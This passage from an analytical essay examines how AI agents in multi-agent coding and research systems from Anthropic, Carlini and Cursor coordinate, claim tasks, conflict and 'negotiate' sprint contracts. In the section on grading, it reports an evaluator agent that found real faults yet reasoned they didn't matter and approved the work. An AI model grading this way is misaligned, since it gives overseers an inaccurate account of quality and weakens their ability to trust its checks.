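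At first, the lead's instructions were too short. When it told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents distracted each other with excessive updates. Anthropic dealt with the duplicated work by improving the lead's instructions rather than by having the subagents talk to each other. It taught the lead to give each subagent an objective, an answer format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also told the lead how much effort to spend, from one agent for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

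In this version, the lead waited for each set of subagents to finish. It couldn't steer them while they worked, and they couldn't coordinate with each other. Influence ran both ways, since the lead's instructions shaped a subagent's search and the subagent's report shaped what the lead did next. But a subagent with a confusing task couldn't ask for a clearer one, and the lead learned of the problem only after the subagent had finished searching.

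Subagents' reports can also lose information on the way to the lead agent. Anthropic compares this to a game of telephone and suggests that subagents store their full results in files and send the lead a reference to them.

On an internal test, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 with subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. According to Anthropic, systems of this kind work mainly because they process more text, not because they coordinate better. They used about 15 times as much text as a chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as much. On a separate test of web search, the amount of text alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The lead agent and the subagents ran on different models, so they were not copies of each other.

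### Peers with locks

Carlini tried a design with no leader, in which 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. The instances couldn't message each other. To claim a task, an instance saved a file with the task's name in a shared folder, and if two instances claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an instance finished, it merged its changes with the others', removed its claim and ended. The harness then started a new instance in its place.

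The project used nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, or about 125 for each of the 16 places. So a typical instance had 15 peers, and dozens of predecessors and successors in its own place alone. One instance accidentally killed the loop that would have started its successors.

Claiming tests worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate ones, because each instance could take a different test. Then the instances moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which was in effect a single huge task. Every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so running 16 of them didn't help. Their shared weights may have contributed, but 16 human programmers compiling the same code would also have hit the same bug first.

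Carlini solved this by randomly choosing most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC, an established compiler, and compiling the rest with the new one. Different instances then ran into different bugs. Two identical copies can likewise use random numbers to pick different tasks, but in this case Carlini put the randomness into the test, and the instances didn't need to exchange anything.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had less success with agents of equal status. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how these agents used a shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks. The agents held locks too long, forgot to release them, or changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. The company then let agents read the file freely but rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read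 it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for a whole piece of work.

The agents may have avoided the hard bug because similar agents looking at the same list tended to agree on the sensible next step. Carlini's instances, too, mostly picked what he calls the "next most obvious" problem. This explanation is simpler than free-riding, since a free-rider spares itself effort by leaving the work to others, and it isn't clear what an agent would save by avoiding a hard bug. Reading what the others were doing could stop an agent from duplicating a task, but it didn't give any agent a reason to take the hard one.

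The company stopped giving the agents equal status. Planners now study the code and create tasks, and workers complete the tasks without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh. Agents organized this way worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later version with thousands of agents, which ran continuously for a week.

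### Peers who can respond to each other

In a still later system from the same company, two planners would sometimes build the same idea in different places without knowing it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Planners that did know about each other could affect what the other did next, but they blocked each other with competing edits, which was even harder to manage.

The developers responded by having agents record their decisions in shared design documents and by adding a neutral agent to settle conflicts between edits. They also let agents change code outside their own areas. Cursor explains that an agent making such a change leaves a comment with its reasons. The change breaks the parts of the program that depended on the old design, and any agent that runs into the resulting error reads the comment and adapts its own work. This resembles committing first in the game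 of chicken, because the first agent acts and the others adapt. But the agents here presumably share the goal of a working program, so an agent that gives way loses little beyond the work of adapting.

The exchange most like bargaining comes from the Anthropic project with the planning instance. Besides the planner, it had a generator, which wrote the software, and an evaluator, which tested it. Before each stage of work, or sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to check it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. They exchanged files until they agreed on what Anthropic calls a "sprint contract". One contract, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. If the finished work fell below a fixed threshold on any of several grades, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

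Each agent ran as one continuous session, with compaction when its context filled up, so the evaluator's objections reached the instance that had made the proposal. In the coding experiment, by contrast, each turn might start with a fresh context. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and the talks before each one. The evaluator stayed but tested the software only once, at the end.

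### Instruction, coordination or bargaining

The table sorts these exchanges into coordination, bargaining and plain instruction, in which one party sets another's task.

| Exchange | Can the receiver reply to the sender? | Kind |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Feature list and progress notes for a successor | No | Instruction, with information |
| A lead's task description for a subagent | Only in its report | Instruction |
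| Lock files in the compiler project | Not in words, but each can respond to the other's claims | Coordination |
| A change to shared code with a comment | Possibly, but it is meant to adapt | Coordination |
| Competing edits by two planners | Yes, with another edit | Failed coordination, perhaps with some conflict |
| Sprint contract | Yes | Coordination through proposals and replies |

The sprint contract is the hardest to classify. Anthropic says the two agents "negotiated" it, and each could refuse what the other proposed. But the evaluator's job was to make sure the generator was building the right thing, and both worked from the same specification. The engineer had made the evaluator sceptical, which gave the agents different roles but not necessarily different interests. It would have been a bargain if the generator had accepted a test it wanted to avoid in return for the evaluator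 dropping another.

The evaluator also didn't seem like a tough negotiator when it graded finished work. In early runs, it found real faults, but then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work without receiving anything in return. The engineer had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times before its grading seemed reasonable.

The planners' competing edits may have involved more conflict. Each planner might have wanted its own design to win, or might have thought its design was better for the project and kept correcting what looked like a mistake. The edits would look much the same either way. Neither planner seems to have offered the other anything, and the neutral agent made that unnecessary.

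These systems contain little bargaining, which is unsurprising because the developers of each project wanted a single result and no instance represented a client with different interests. When conflicts arose, the developers usually added a rule, a clearer assignment or an agent with the power to decide. We can learn little from these accounts about what instances would do if they had to settle conflicts themselves while working for people who wanted different things.

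### What the developers' reports leave open

Anthropic and Cursor sell the kinds of systems they describe, and they choose which projects to write about. Their accounts of failures are probably more reliable than their accounts of successes, since a company has little reason to invent a failure. But they usually report failures along with a remedy that worked, and they may have abandoned other projects without reporting them.

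The reports also contain few controlled comparisons. Anthropic's engineer gave the same request for a game-making program to the system with the generator and evaluator and to a single agent. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the larger system's game was playable. But each was run only once, and the larger system cost more than 20 times as much. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra work rather than from the exchange between the agents.

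Developers also tend to change several things at once. Cursor's move to planners and workers gave the agents different roles, stopped the workers coordinating with each other, and added a fresh start after every cycle. Any of these changes could explain why the agents took on harder work. The two systems with locks are also hard to compare, because they used different models, jobs and locking methods. Anthropic's engineer cut the system back drastically and found that it worked less well, but it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then began removing one part at a time, which is a better method, though it still relied on one person's judgement of the results.

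Outsiders have checked some of the products. Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, reviewed Carlini's compiler and thought it resembled a competent textbook implementation, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Willison also describes a trial in which Cursor's browser displayed Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work because one of the agents had switched it off while others were still building that part. We can't tell from the working browser whether the other agents agreed with this decision, objected to it or never noticed.

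An outsider would need each agent's instructions as well as its messages to distinguish bargaining from coordination, because the messages alone may not show whether the agents' interests conflicted. Carlini's project is unusually open, in that anyone can read its version history and see the instances claiming tasks. But if Git rejected a claim because another instance had already claimed the task, the rejected claim probably wouldn't appear in the shared history, so the record is least complete where two instances tried to claim the same task.
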